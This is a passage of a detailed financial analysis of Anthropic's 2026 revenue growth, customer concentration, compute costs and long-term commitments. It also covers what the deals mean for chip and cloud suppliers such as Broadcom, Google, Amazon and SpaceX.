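| $100,000 to $1 million | about 10,000 | $1.0 billion | not disclosed |
| All customers above $100,000 | over 11,900 | $5.2 billion | $26.1 billion |
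| Less than $100,000 | about 40 million | none | about $9.2 billion |

The large customers paid five times the minimum that the thresholds imply. The 10,000 customers in the $100,000 to $1 million range must have paid between $1 billion and $10 billion in total. The 1,900 or so customers above $1 million therefore paid between $16 billion and $25 billion, which is 46% to 71% of all revenue. If the proportions were similar in early April, the 1,000 customers in the announcement accounted for $14 billion to $21 billion of the run rate.

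The small customers paid about $230 each on average, close to the price of a year on the $20 monthly plan.

The S-1 counts what customers paid over twelve months, a stricter measure than the annualized spending in the April post. By this measure, the number of customers paying at least $100,000 rose from over 950 to over 11,900 in a year.

That increase of more than twelvefold is about the same as the growth in revenue. Many of the 11,900 were probably already customers with smaller bills in September 2025, when Anthropic said it served over 300,000 businesses. Changing definitions make other comparisons difficult. The September 2025 announcement counted large accounts by run rate, and in August 2026 the company reportedly told investors that it had 6,000 customers spending $100,000 a year. That number is unlikely to have doubled to 11,900 in the following weeks, so the 6,000 probably came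 from an earlier date or a different definition.

Net revenue retention is better evidence that existing customers were spending more. It compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, counting those who left as zero. Anthropic's was about 900% at the end of September, so these customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, while total revenue had grown a little over twelvefold. If Anthropic calculated retention across all its customers, those it already had a year earlier were supplying roughly 70% of its revenue.

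Retention of 900% is extraordinary, but it is an average weighted by spending, so a few accounts that grew enormously can keep it high even if many others left. The figure also covers a year in which Claude's users were still discovering what they could do with it.

### The largest accounts

In 2025, two customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $550 million. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), takes the percentages from Reuters' reporting on a draft of the S-1, which did not name the customers. According to the article, some investors had guessed that Anthropic's top two customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that let programmers choose among models from several companies.

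The guess is plausible, and it would matter because such customers can replace Claude without asking their own users to change tools. Sacra reports that Cursor has built its own model, Composer 2.5, on an openly available Chinese model. Anthropic also competes with these customers through Claude Code. According to a Forbes report that Sacra cites, the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a rival product for reviewing contracts.

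Anthropic's revenue was less concentrated among a few customers by 2026, but still highly concentrated. No customer supplied more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, but the top five together supplied about 25%, or $8.3 billion. They averaged nearly $1.7 billion each.

The top five customers' share of revenue was probably higher around the time of the April announcement. Customers outside the top five brought in 79% of third-quarter revenue, leaving about $3.6 billion for the top five. Subtracting that from their nine-month total gives about $4.7 billion for the first half, or 29% of revenue in that period. At that share, they would have accounted for almost $9 billion of the $30 billion run rate. This assumes that the nine-month and third-quarter figures refer to the same five companies.

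### Contracts and new models

Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment. Kahn, citing the S-1, reports that contracts let customers reduce their usage or leave with limited or no notice, while Anthropic must pay for much of its compute regardless of demand.

At the end of June, customers had committed to pay Anthropic about $10.8 billion for services it had not yet provided. By the end of September, this contracted future revenue had reached about $13.8 billion. It grew more slowly than sales, falling from about 85 days of sales at the second quarter's pace to about 75 days at the third quarter's. Some of it covers later years, because Anthropic has been signing multi-year contracts.

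Customers who have committed to little spending by contract may still plan to stay. Businesses that pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour usually haven't promised to use any, yet they rarely stop. But AI customers have more reason to switch suppliers, because a different model can give them better results or a lower bill, while a new electricity supplier doesn't provide better electricity.

Anthropic has tried to make its revenue firmer by offering cheaper tokens to customers who commit to a fixed minimum spend over several years, with no right to cancel.

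Customers also switch quickly to newer models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue reportedly came from models six months old or less. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a breakdown of July spending on Claude from Ramp, a corporate card provider. The ten models listed account for 63% of the total, including only 3 percentage points from the three that Anthropic had released the previous autumn.

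The pattern extends beyond Claude. Vercel, which hosts web applications, found that AI models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*). A customer who switches from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 is still Anthropic's customer, but rapid turnover means that customers have a routine for testing and adopting new models, which they can also use to change suppliers.

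| Feature of Anthropic's revenue | If a rival's model is better | If prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| Usage fees make up 79% | The bill shrinks as soon as the customer sends work elsewhere | After a 20% price cut, usage must rise 25% to keep revenue level |
| Many customers can leave with little notice | A lost customer disappears from the run rate within about four weeks | Customers can demand the new price without waiting for a renewal |
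| Some have agreed to a minimum spend | They owe the minimum until the contract ends | Revenue holds up at first, but customers will want better terms at renewal |
| Most revenue comes from recent models | One weak release can put most of the revenue at risk within months | A lower price on a new model reaches most customers quickly |
| Five customers supply about a quarter | One decision could remove some $2 billion a year | Large buyers can bargain for discounts |

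### The strains of April

In the weeks around the $30 billion announcement, users ran into tighter limits and periodic outages because Anthropic did not have enough compute, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains* (April 23, 2026). Some developers thought Opus 4.6 had become worse and accused the company of quietly downgrading it. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored much better on benchmarks, but users complained of bugs, uneven performance and higher token costs.

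The complaint about token costs bears on the revenue figures, because a model that uses more tokens for the same task raises customers' bills even if they get no more work done. Some of the revenue growth that spring may have come from this, although no published figure shows how much.

Anthropic also confused some subscribers on its $20 plan, who found that it no longer included Claude Code. After a backlash, the company said this was a limited test. OpenAI used the opportunity to court frustrated developers.

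None of this stopped the growth, and by the end of May the run rate had risen by more than half. The capacity limits are partly a good sign, since they mean customers wanted to buy more than Anthropic could supply, and the April run rate might have been higher with more chips. But a business that depends on Claude for daily work has good reason to set up a second supplier after a few outages, and Anthropic might not lose revenue from that until months later.

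### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic had warned that the Pentagon's supply chain risk label could cost it billions of dollars, mainly in lost sales to businesses that also work with the US military. SiliconANGLE reported that Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, told Bloomberg that some customers respected the company because it "demonstrates its principles".

The dispute also brought in new users. Axios reported that it won Anthropic support from AI safety advocates and critics of President Trump, and that the resulting surge in usage briefly made Claude the top app in Apple's US App Store. But those users could replace only a small part of the business revenue at risk. Adding $1 billion to the run rate takes about 4 million new subscribers at $20 a month.

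Sales to large customers were stronger than the warning suggested. The number of customers spending more than $1 million a year doubled between February and early April, at the height of the dispute. This is the best evidence that any losses were small compared with the growth. It doesn't show how many contracts Anthropic lost or failed to win, and some customers with military business may have waited for the courts to rule before deciding.

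### Why demand weakened in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after growing 144% in the second. Observers have offered at least four explanations for the slowdown besides the summer season.

Price cuts, the easiest cause to measure, explain only a small part of the slowdown. Without the $600 million reduction that Nolan reported, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%. But the $600 million may not include revenue lost when customers switched to cheaper Anthropic models, and that loss could have been larger.

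Weaker models are Mowshowitz's main explanation. He writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Fable, Anthropic's most capable widely sold model, had data-retention terms that put off some customers. It was also expensive, which Willison thinks limited its use. In Ramp's data, Fable accounted for 8% of July spending on Claude and Opus 4.8 for 28%.

Competition from OpenAI fits the timing of Anthropic's slower growth. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, and its revenue rose by about $3.3 billion in the quarter. If Anthropic had repeated its second-quarter growth of 144%, which was never likely, it would have earned about $11 billion more than it did. Sales won by OpenAI could therefore account for at most about 30% of the difference, before allowing for OpenAI's lower prices.

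Tighter budgets may have mattered most among the largest buyers. As early as June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described "sticker shock" at American companies. It cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after companies invested in AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

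SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that spending by this group peaked in July, based on Ramp's transaction data from more than 85,000 US businesses. The data cover AI spending in general, and Ramp's customers may not resemble Anthropic's.

Still, Anthropic's own figures suggest something similar. If the top five customers supplied 29% of revenue in both of the first two quarters, their spending rose only 6% in the third, from about $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion, while other customers' spending rose by more than 60%. The exact percentages depend on that assumption, but the top five's falling share means they grew more slowly than the rest. The top five explain only part of the slowdown, because the other customers' growth was also well below 144%.

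### Optimists and sceptics

In June, Patience wrote that the doubling of million-dollar customers indicated "pricing power and genuine stickiness", and noted that eight of the ten largest US companies were paying for Claude. The customer count alone does not support that conclusion, because it measures spending at one moment, not how long customers stay or what they would pay if they had to choose again.

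Later evidence supports him better. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reported that Anthropic earned more from tokens in July than any competitor, even though its tokens cost more. The 900% retention figure also shows that customers who were free to leave had greatly increased their total spending.

Sceptics think this freedom will matter more as cheaper models improve. Patience is more cautious about prices in a later newsletter, *Patience on AI* (2026). He argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what companies such as Anthropic can charge even if few customers switch, because the option to switch gives buyers bargaining power. The Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn reports in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* (2026) that an index of Anthropic's token prices had fallen to a record low by October, and that, in Ramp's data, AI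 use was still growing fast while spending was flat at best.

Blodget (2026) drew the strongest conclusion from the third quarter, writing in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* that the company seemed to have "barely" grown from July to September. The run rates for those months roughly support this. But the run rate then rose 14% in October, which is hard to reconcile with customers leaving in large numbers.

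Wallstreetcn had calculated that Anthropic needed to grow 10% to 13% a month in the fourth quarter to reach the $100 billion run rate that investors expected by the end of the year. Growth in October was slightly above that range. From $81 billion, Anthropic would need to grow about 11% in each of the two remaining months, and most of its customers have not signed contracts committing them to the spending this would require.

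## What the computing behind the revenue cost

Anthropic lost about 35 cents on every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, which ended six days before it announced the $30 billion run rate. It made an operating profit in the second quarter and a small loss in the third. By November it had committed to spend $900.9 billion over the next two decades, mostly on compute.

A run rate measures only sales, so it doesn't show what the computing cost. A company that bought compute for $2 and resold it for $1 could reach a run rate of $30 billion as long as investors covered the losses. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent even more than that, $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That fell to about 72 cents a year later and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

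### The first half of 2026, line by line

Kahn gives the costs of serving customers and of research, and Parekh gives the accounting charges on notes. The rows marked "by subtraction" show what remains after those amounts are subtracted.

| January to June 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | −$2.4 billion |
| Research | −$9.7 billion |
| Other operating costs (by subtraction) | −$4.9 billion |
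| **Operating loss** | **−$0.7 billion** |
| Change in the value of convertible notes | −$72.4 billion |
| Similar charge on agreements to sell notes | −$8.8 billion |
| Other income, presumably mostly interest (by subtraction) | about $1.1 billion |
| **Net loss** | **−$80.7 billion** |

Serving customers cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, a gross margin of 85%. The total cost of serving them rose 135% from a year earlier while revenue rose fourteenfold, so the cost per dollar fell from about 88 cents in the first half of 2025. These figures depend partly on how Anthropic divides the cost of its chips between answering customers' requests and training new models, since the same chips can do both.

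Anthropic treats the cloud companies' cut of marketplace sales as a sales and marketing expense, so it is part of the $4.9 billion of other operating costs. The cut would be about $1.3 billion for the half-year at 16% of those sales, or about $2 billion at 25%.

The 85% margin also makes Anthropic's April lead over OpenAI less certain. The earlier estimate of the cut used a leaked gross margin of about 50%. If Amazon takes half of the gross profit, it would get about 43% of each sale at an 85% margin. If all three cloud companies took that share, the $30 billion run rate would fall to about $24 billion, roughly level with OpenAI's. But Axios' source described a 6% to 10% reduction in the run rate, which implies a cut of only 13% to 21%. That is more direct evidence, so Anthropic was probably still ahead.

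US accounting rules put the cost of employee share awards on the same line as the employee's salary, so researchers' awards count as research and salespeople's as sales. The awards probably came to a little over $2 billion for the half-year, judging by the adjusted results below.

Without the research costs, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $9 billion, or 55% of revenue. But research is more like a running cost than an optional investment, because most of the company's revenue comes from recent models. If it stopped developing new ones, much of that revenue would probably disappear within a year or so.

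### Two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute, or $1.35?

Kahn reports that Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. He also describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs for research. Adding the $2.4 billion for serving customers brings the total to $12.1 billion, which works out to only $1.35 of revenue for each dollar spent.

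Part of the gap comes from the period measured. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports Anthropic's "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by the cost of compute and infrastructure. It was 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 alone, when revenue was $11.6 billion and compute cost $5.6 billion, up from below 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025.

The ratio for the whole first half was 1.82. Sacra puts compute and infrastructure expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months and $9.9 billion for the third quarter, which leaves $8.9 billion for the first half.

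The rest of the gap almost certainly comes from the $9.7 billion, because compute for research cannot have cost more than the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on all compute. The $9.7 billion is most likely the entire research and development expense, including salaries and share awards. In that case, research used up to about $6.5 billion of compute, and staff and other items made up the remaining $3 billion or so.

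"More than two dollars" was accurate for Anthropic's best quarter but not for the half-year, and in the third quarter the ratio fell to 1.72.

### Operating results by quarter

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
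| Operating result | −$1,667 million | $974 million | −$567 million |
| Adjusted operating result | about −$0.6 billion | about $2.2 billion | $2.463 billion |
| Adjusted margin | about −12% | 19% | 15% |

The first-quarter column comes from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year figures. From the first quarter to the second, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and compute costs rose by about $2.2 billion, which left about $4.6 billion more for everything else.

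In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 80 cents of each additional dollar of revenue on compute. In an explanation quoted by Rijo, Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

Either the donation charges or the extra cost of short-term compute could account for the $567 million loss. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic has said that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts, but has not disclosed how much more. A 13% premium would equal the whole loss.

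Anthropic paid more for compute because it grew faster than planned. It contracts for compute so far ahead that its capacity in summer 2026 reflected the demand it had expected in 2025. When customers wanted more, it had to rent whatever it could find. Nolan writes that Anthropic expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure comes online, which would improve margins if demand holds up.

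Anthropic's adjusted figure leaves out share-based pay and the non-cash charitable charges. The adjusted and reported results for the third quarter differ by $3.0 billion, so share-based pay was about $1.0 billion.

Leaving out the donation charges seems reasonable for judging the business of selling Claude, at least if they do not recur at this size. Share awards are harder to leave out because, although they use no cash, they reduce other shareholders' stakes, and without them Anthropic would presumably have to pay higher salaries. Deducting share awards but not donations gives the $1.4 billion profit above, about 8% of revenue, which is probably the fairest single figure for the quarter.

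Even the adjusted profit leaves little room for price cuts. It would have nearly disappeared if Anthropic's average price had been 15% lower in the third quarter and customers had used Claude the same amount.

### Why the net losses were so large

Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion in the third quarter. Together, these losses were more than three times its revenue for those nine months. Almost all of the losses came from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

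Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can exchange the loan for shares worth $100 today. If the share price triples, those shares are worth $300. The company then reports that it owes $300 and books a loss of $200, although it has paid nothing and its business is doing well.

Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May, which made its convertible notes far more valuable, so it recorded a $72.4 billion expense for the half-year. It recorded another $21.9 billion in the third quarter, including charges on some similar instruments. Mowshowitz considers the notes already converted in practice. Conversion should end these charges, but the fourth-quarter accounts may include a last large one because the November share sale valued the company even higher.

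Parekh reports that The Information calculated a first-half loss of about $8.4 billion by removing only the $72.4 billion. But he also says that a further $8.8 billion came from fair-value accounting. Removing both leaves a profit of roughly $0.4 billion.

Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same period of 2025. According to Tully, its capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026 because other companies owned most of the data centers and chips it used. Anthropic has now begun to buy some of the chips itself.

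### The $900.9 billion of commitments

The accounts cover compute that Anthropic has already used. It has contracted for much more, and the total in its November 10 filing was $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule:

| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
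| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

The first two rows add up to $451.6 billion, an average of about $106 billion a year over the four and a quarter years from the end of September 2026 to the end of 2030. The average is lower after 2030, presumably because contracts run out rather than because Anthropic is expected to need less compute.

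The compute commitments average $106 billion a year, which is three and a half times the $30 billion run rate of April and 1.3 times the $81 billion run rate of October. The comparison with April is a little unfair, since Anthropic signed some of these contracts months later, when its revenue was much higher. The commitments for the first twelve months are below the October run rate but nearly double the third quarter's annualized compute cost of about $39 billion.

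EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion beyond this total, under arrangements that have no fixed dollar amount. These payments could bring the total above $1 trillion.

The Financial Times estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of about $602 billion a year to justify its commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026) explains the calculation, which it takes from a report in Mint:

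1. Treat the commitments as roughly $1 trillion of invested capital.
2. Require a return of 20% a year after tax, or $200 billion.
3. Add back tax at 17%, which gives about $241 billion of operating profit.
4. Assume that operating profit is 40% of revenue, which gives $602 billion.

Requiring a 20% return on Anthropic's $1 trillion of compute rent seems much too demanding. Most investments of that size require the money at the start, while Anthropic will pay over almost twenty years, partly out of revenue from the same compute. The rent is also an operating cost, already deducted in the 40% margin, so requiring a return on it as well counts much of the same cost twice.

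### If growth stopped

A simpler test is whether Anthropic could pay what it owes through 2030. In the third quarter, it spent about $4.6 billion on salaries, the cloud companies' cut and other costs besides compute, excluding share awards and donation matching. If it kept spending at that rate, those costs would total about $79 billion by the end of 2030. Adding the $451.6 billion of commitments, Anthropic would need about $530 billion.

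At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Sacra, and could borrow another $14.8 billion. The November share sales added about $118 billion before fees, bringing the total cash and investments to roughly $250 billion. The table shows how long the $250 billion would last at different levels of revenue, ignoring taxes, interest and any new borrowing or share sales.

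| Average revenue per year | Shortfall by the end of 2030 | What happens to the $250 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion, the April run rate | $403 billion | Runs out around the middle of 2029 |
| $66 billion | $250 billion | Just lasts to the end of 2030 |
| $81 billion, the October run rate | $186 billion | About $64 billion remains |
| $125 billion | none | Untouched |

Anthropic could probably meet its commitments through 2030 even if revenue never rose above October's level. Before the share sales, it would have needed revenue to average about $94 billion to meet them. To cover its costs from revenue alone, it needs an average of about $125 billion. That is roughly 54% above the October run rate and well below the $190 billion or more that it reportedly projects for 2028.

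These estimates are rough, and some of the assumptions are generous. If revenue stopped growing, it might well start to fall, because price cuts would continue and customers can leave at short notice. Anthropic would also enter 2031 with about $449 billion of commitments left and little cash. It acknowledged the risk in its S-1, saying it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its obligations.

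If Anthropic buys too little compute, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not be able to pay. Dario Amodei said at the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2025 that the company tries to limit this danger by planning around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. The table is broadly consistent with that, but only because investors supplied so much cash. Mowshowitz points out that by October Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it.

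### How much Anthropic could cancel or resell

As of the November 2 filing, about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments, or 24%, came from arrangements that Anthropic can terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met. This is the most Anthropic could avoid by choice, because the unmet conditions may be met later. Ending a contract could also involve a fee. If all these arrangements were canceled or never took effect, about $680 billion to $690 billion in commitments would remain.

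In Tully's figures from the October filing, 70% of the $630 billion in seven large contracts is non-cancellable, which gives a lower firm amount of about $441 billion. This figure and the higher one cover different sets of contracts, so they do not necessarily conflict.

Some long-term contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic must pay for capacity even if it does not use it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the amount owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft regardless of use at $276.2 billion or more. But Anthropic pays only as they deliver the capacity. If a data center opens a year late, the payments also start later, which protects Anthropic's cash but may force it to rent expensive short-term compute again.

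Anthropic might be able to resell unused capacity if its contracts allow it, but the price would depend on why the capacity was unused. If customers had moved to OpenAI or Google, those companies would need more chips and might pay well. If businesses were cutting their spending on AI in general, other AI companies would have spare capacity too, and Anthropic would probably recover only a small part of what it owed.

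## What the growth meant for chip and cloud suppliers

The computing deal that Anthropic announced together with its $30 billion run rate will probably cost it $30 billion to $42 billion a year once all the capacity is running. By autumn 2026, Anthropic had signed other large contracts with Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and several smaller cloud companies. Some of these suppliers also own part of Anthropic. In the second quarter, Amazon's gains from the rising value of its investments, mainly Anthropic, were almost twice its operating income.

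### The deal with Google and Broadcom

Broadcom helps Google design TPUs and supplies them. Google uses the chips for its own products and rents some to other companies through its cloud service. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on them. According to Verdict, Anthropic gets new TPU capacity under the April deal starting in 2027, part of it from Google Cloud and part through Broadcom.

The 3.5-gigawatt figure comes from Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which the company filed with the SEC the same day, and covers the capacity that Anthropic will "access through Broadcom". Anthropic's use of this capacity depends on its commercial success, but Broadcom did not define that success or explain who pays if Anthropic falls short. Broadcom also disclosed two agreements with Google alone and mentioned no such condition for either. One is to develop and supply future TPUs, and the other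 is to supply networking and other parts for Google's AI racks until as late as 2031.

Anthropic was already a large Broadcom customer. In September 2025 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that an unnamed company had ordered $10 billion of TPU racks (cabinets of connected chips). In December he identified the company as Anthropic and disclosed another $11 billion order, according to The Next Web. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated in April that Broadcom would receive $21 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026, equal to the two orders combined, and $42 billion in 2027.

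Tan had told investors in March that he expected more than $100 billion from AI chips in 2027, according to SiliconANGLE. If he and Mizuho were both right, Anthropic would account for up to two-fifths of that. Broadcom's shares rose about 3% in late trading on the day of the announcement.

### What 3.5 gigawatts would cost to use

The companies did not disclose a price, according to Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026), but the usual cost of a gigawatt gives a rough idea. Epoch AI estimates that a large American cloud company spends about $8.5 billion a year to own and run an AI data center with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment. That figure spreads the price of the chips and buildings over their working lives and includes electricity, staff and the cost of capital. At that rate, 3.5 gigawatts would cost almost $30 billion a year.

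Anthropic might pay more than $8.5 billion, because that figure covers only the owner's costs. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) put the rent for a gigawatt of Nvidia chips at about $12 billion a year. 22V Research (2026) found that recent deals with the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda cost about $16 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips.

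TPUs may be cheaper than Nvidia's chips. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) suggests one possible reading of a TPU contract, in which 1.2 gigawatts would cost about $12 billion a year, or $10 billion a year per gigawatt.

| Basis for the estimate | One gigawatt for a year | 3.5 gigawatts for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's cost if the chips last seven years | $7 billion | $25 billion |
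| Owner's cost, Epoch AI's main estimate | $8.5 billion | $30 billion |
| TPU contract of October 2025, on one reading | $10 billion | $35 billion |
| Rent for Nvidia chips, August 2026 | $12 billion | $42 billion |
| Owner's cost if the chips last three years | $13 billion | $46 billion |
| Rent in the Nscale and Lambda deals | $16 billion | $56 billion |

A range of $30 billion to $42 billion seems most likely, because suppliers want to earn more than their costs and a buyer of several gigawatts can presumably negotiate a lower price than a buyer of a few hundred megawatts. Epoch AI counts only the power used by computing equipment. If Broadcom's 3.5 gigawatts also includes cooling and other overheads, the estimates that use Epoch AI's figures are about 14% too high.

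In April, Anthropic agreed to take capacity that would cost as much each year as its run rate, or up to 40% more. The capacity only starts to arrive in 2027, so Anthropic didn't have to pay for it out of April's sales. The annual cost is 37% to 52% of October's $81 billion run rate. If Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue for each dollar it spent on this capacity, as it did across all its compute in the third quarter, the capacity would support about $52 billion to $72 billion of annual revenue.

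A figure from the S-1 suggests a similar cost. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic owes $125.2 billion in rent, before interest, on five-year leases for computing equipment, an average of about $25 billion a year. The leases are for a project called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the sites, supply the power and manage the data centers. This is only a loose check, because the leases may cover more or less than the 3.5 gigawatts.

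### How lenders paid for the chips

Broadcom's April filing mentioned talks with "certain operational and financial partners". Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the kind of arrangement that followed. Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion of debt to a company called AI XPV Platform, which exists only for this transaction. It works as follows:

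1. AI XPV Platform borrows the money in about 16 stages and buys more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems.
2. Anthropic leases the systems for five years, and its payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
3. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks.
4. If the sale raises too little, Broadcom covers the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

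Most of the debt that Broadcom backs pays 5.75% interest. Investors demanded 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't back. Epoch AI points out that this gap is due partly to Broadcom's backing and partly to the borrower repaying the backed debt first.

The arrangement lets Broadcom sell chips to Anthropic, which could not have paid for them all at once, but Broadcom takes on some of the risk that Anthropic fails. That risk could be larger than it looks, because Anthropic would be most likely to stop paying when demand for AI was weak, which is also when used TPUs would sell for the least.

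Google takes a similar risk on data center buildings. Five projects with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity raised about $15.2 billion of debt. The company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google protects the lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying. For its support at one site, Lake Mariner, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

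Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to limit compute growth soon. That seems right for 2026, because lenders supplied much of this money before Anthropic's revenue surged. But the borrowing has grown quickly. Forkast puts the debt behind Anthropic's chip leases at $71 billion, about twice the amount in the Apollo deal. This debt is not on Anthropic's balance sheet.

### Google

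Google's largest disclosed contract is a hosting agreement signed with Anthropic in March 2026 and amended through October. It may include the Google Cloud part of the April deal. According to Sean, the minimum payment was about $114.5 billion in the October version of the S-1 and $121.3 billion a week later. The agreement runs to July 2033, and the later minimum averages $16.5 billion a year. Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity from Google and other providers that arrives between 2028 and 2031.

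Ehsan reported that Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% in the third quarter, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not disclose how much of this came from Anthropic. Alphabet does not name Anthropic in its 2026 filings, where it refers to "a private company".

Alphabet's shares fell sharply on October 29, the day after it reported these results. Its growth was below analysts' expectations, and it had spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the quarter, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

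### Amazon

Amazon and Anthropic announced their current agreement on April 20, 2026, two weeks after the Google and Broadcom deal. Anthropic committed to up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach.

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), grew 37% in the second quarter and 39.3% in the third, its fastest growth in nearly five years. Amazon (2026) put AWS's annualized revenue at $184 billion. Anthropic's minimum spending averages $11 billion a year, about 6% of that.

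AWS's annualized revenue had risen by about $52 billion in a year. Even if all $11 billion of Anthropic's spending were new, it would explain only about a fifth of that increase, and Anthropic was already spending money on AWS the year before. Anthropic could be spending more than its average minimum, but most of AWS's growth probably came from other customers.

D'Innocenzio reports that Amazon's shares still fell 7% in late trading on the day of the third-quarter results. One reason was that Amazon's investments had exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion over twelve months. Even so, Andy Jassy, the chief executive, planned $220 billion of capital spending for 2026. He said customers were "gobbling it up", and predicted that AWS would grow 40% in each of the next two years.

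### Microsoft and Nvidia

On November 18, 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. By the time of the S-1, Anthropic's minimum Azure commitment had grown to $44.9 billion.

Payments to Microsoft start in November 2026, so its results up to September do not include them. Anthropic can cancel any capacity Microsoft fails to deliver. That right could matter soon, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

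Nvidia benefits mostly through other suppliers, which buy its chips and rent them to Anthropic. IDC (2026) argued in May that Anthropic's deal with SpaceX strengthened Nvidia's position, because Anthropic had access to Amazon's and Google's chips but still chose Nvidia's for its largest new contract. Anthropic may have chosen SpaceX more for speed than for the chips, since SpaceX could deliver within months. 22V Research expects Nvidia's share of Anthropic's capacity to peak in 2027, and chips from Broadcom to make up over 70% of that capacity by the end of the decade.

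### SpaceX

SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI and its data centers, gained directly from Anthropic's shortage of compute. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for about 300 megawatts of compute through May 2029, according to Particle's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute*. That works out to $50 billion per gigawatt per year, roughly four times the usual rent. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues attribute the price to SpaceX's ability to supply large amounts of compute three to five months after an order.

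By October the agreements were worth up to $120.5 billion. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December. That is $37 billion a year, more than Anthropic's $30 billion revenue run rate in early April. At $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, a year of payments would buy 0.7 to 1.2 gigawatts.

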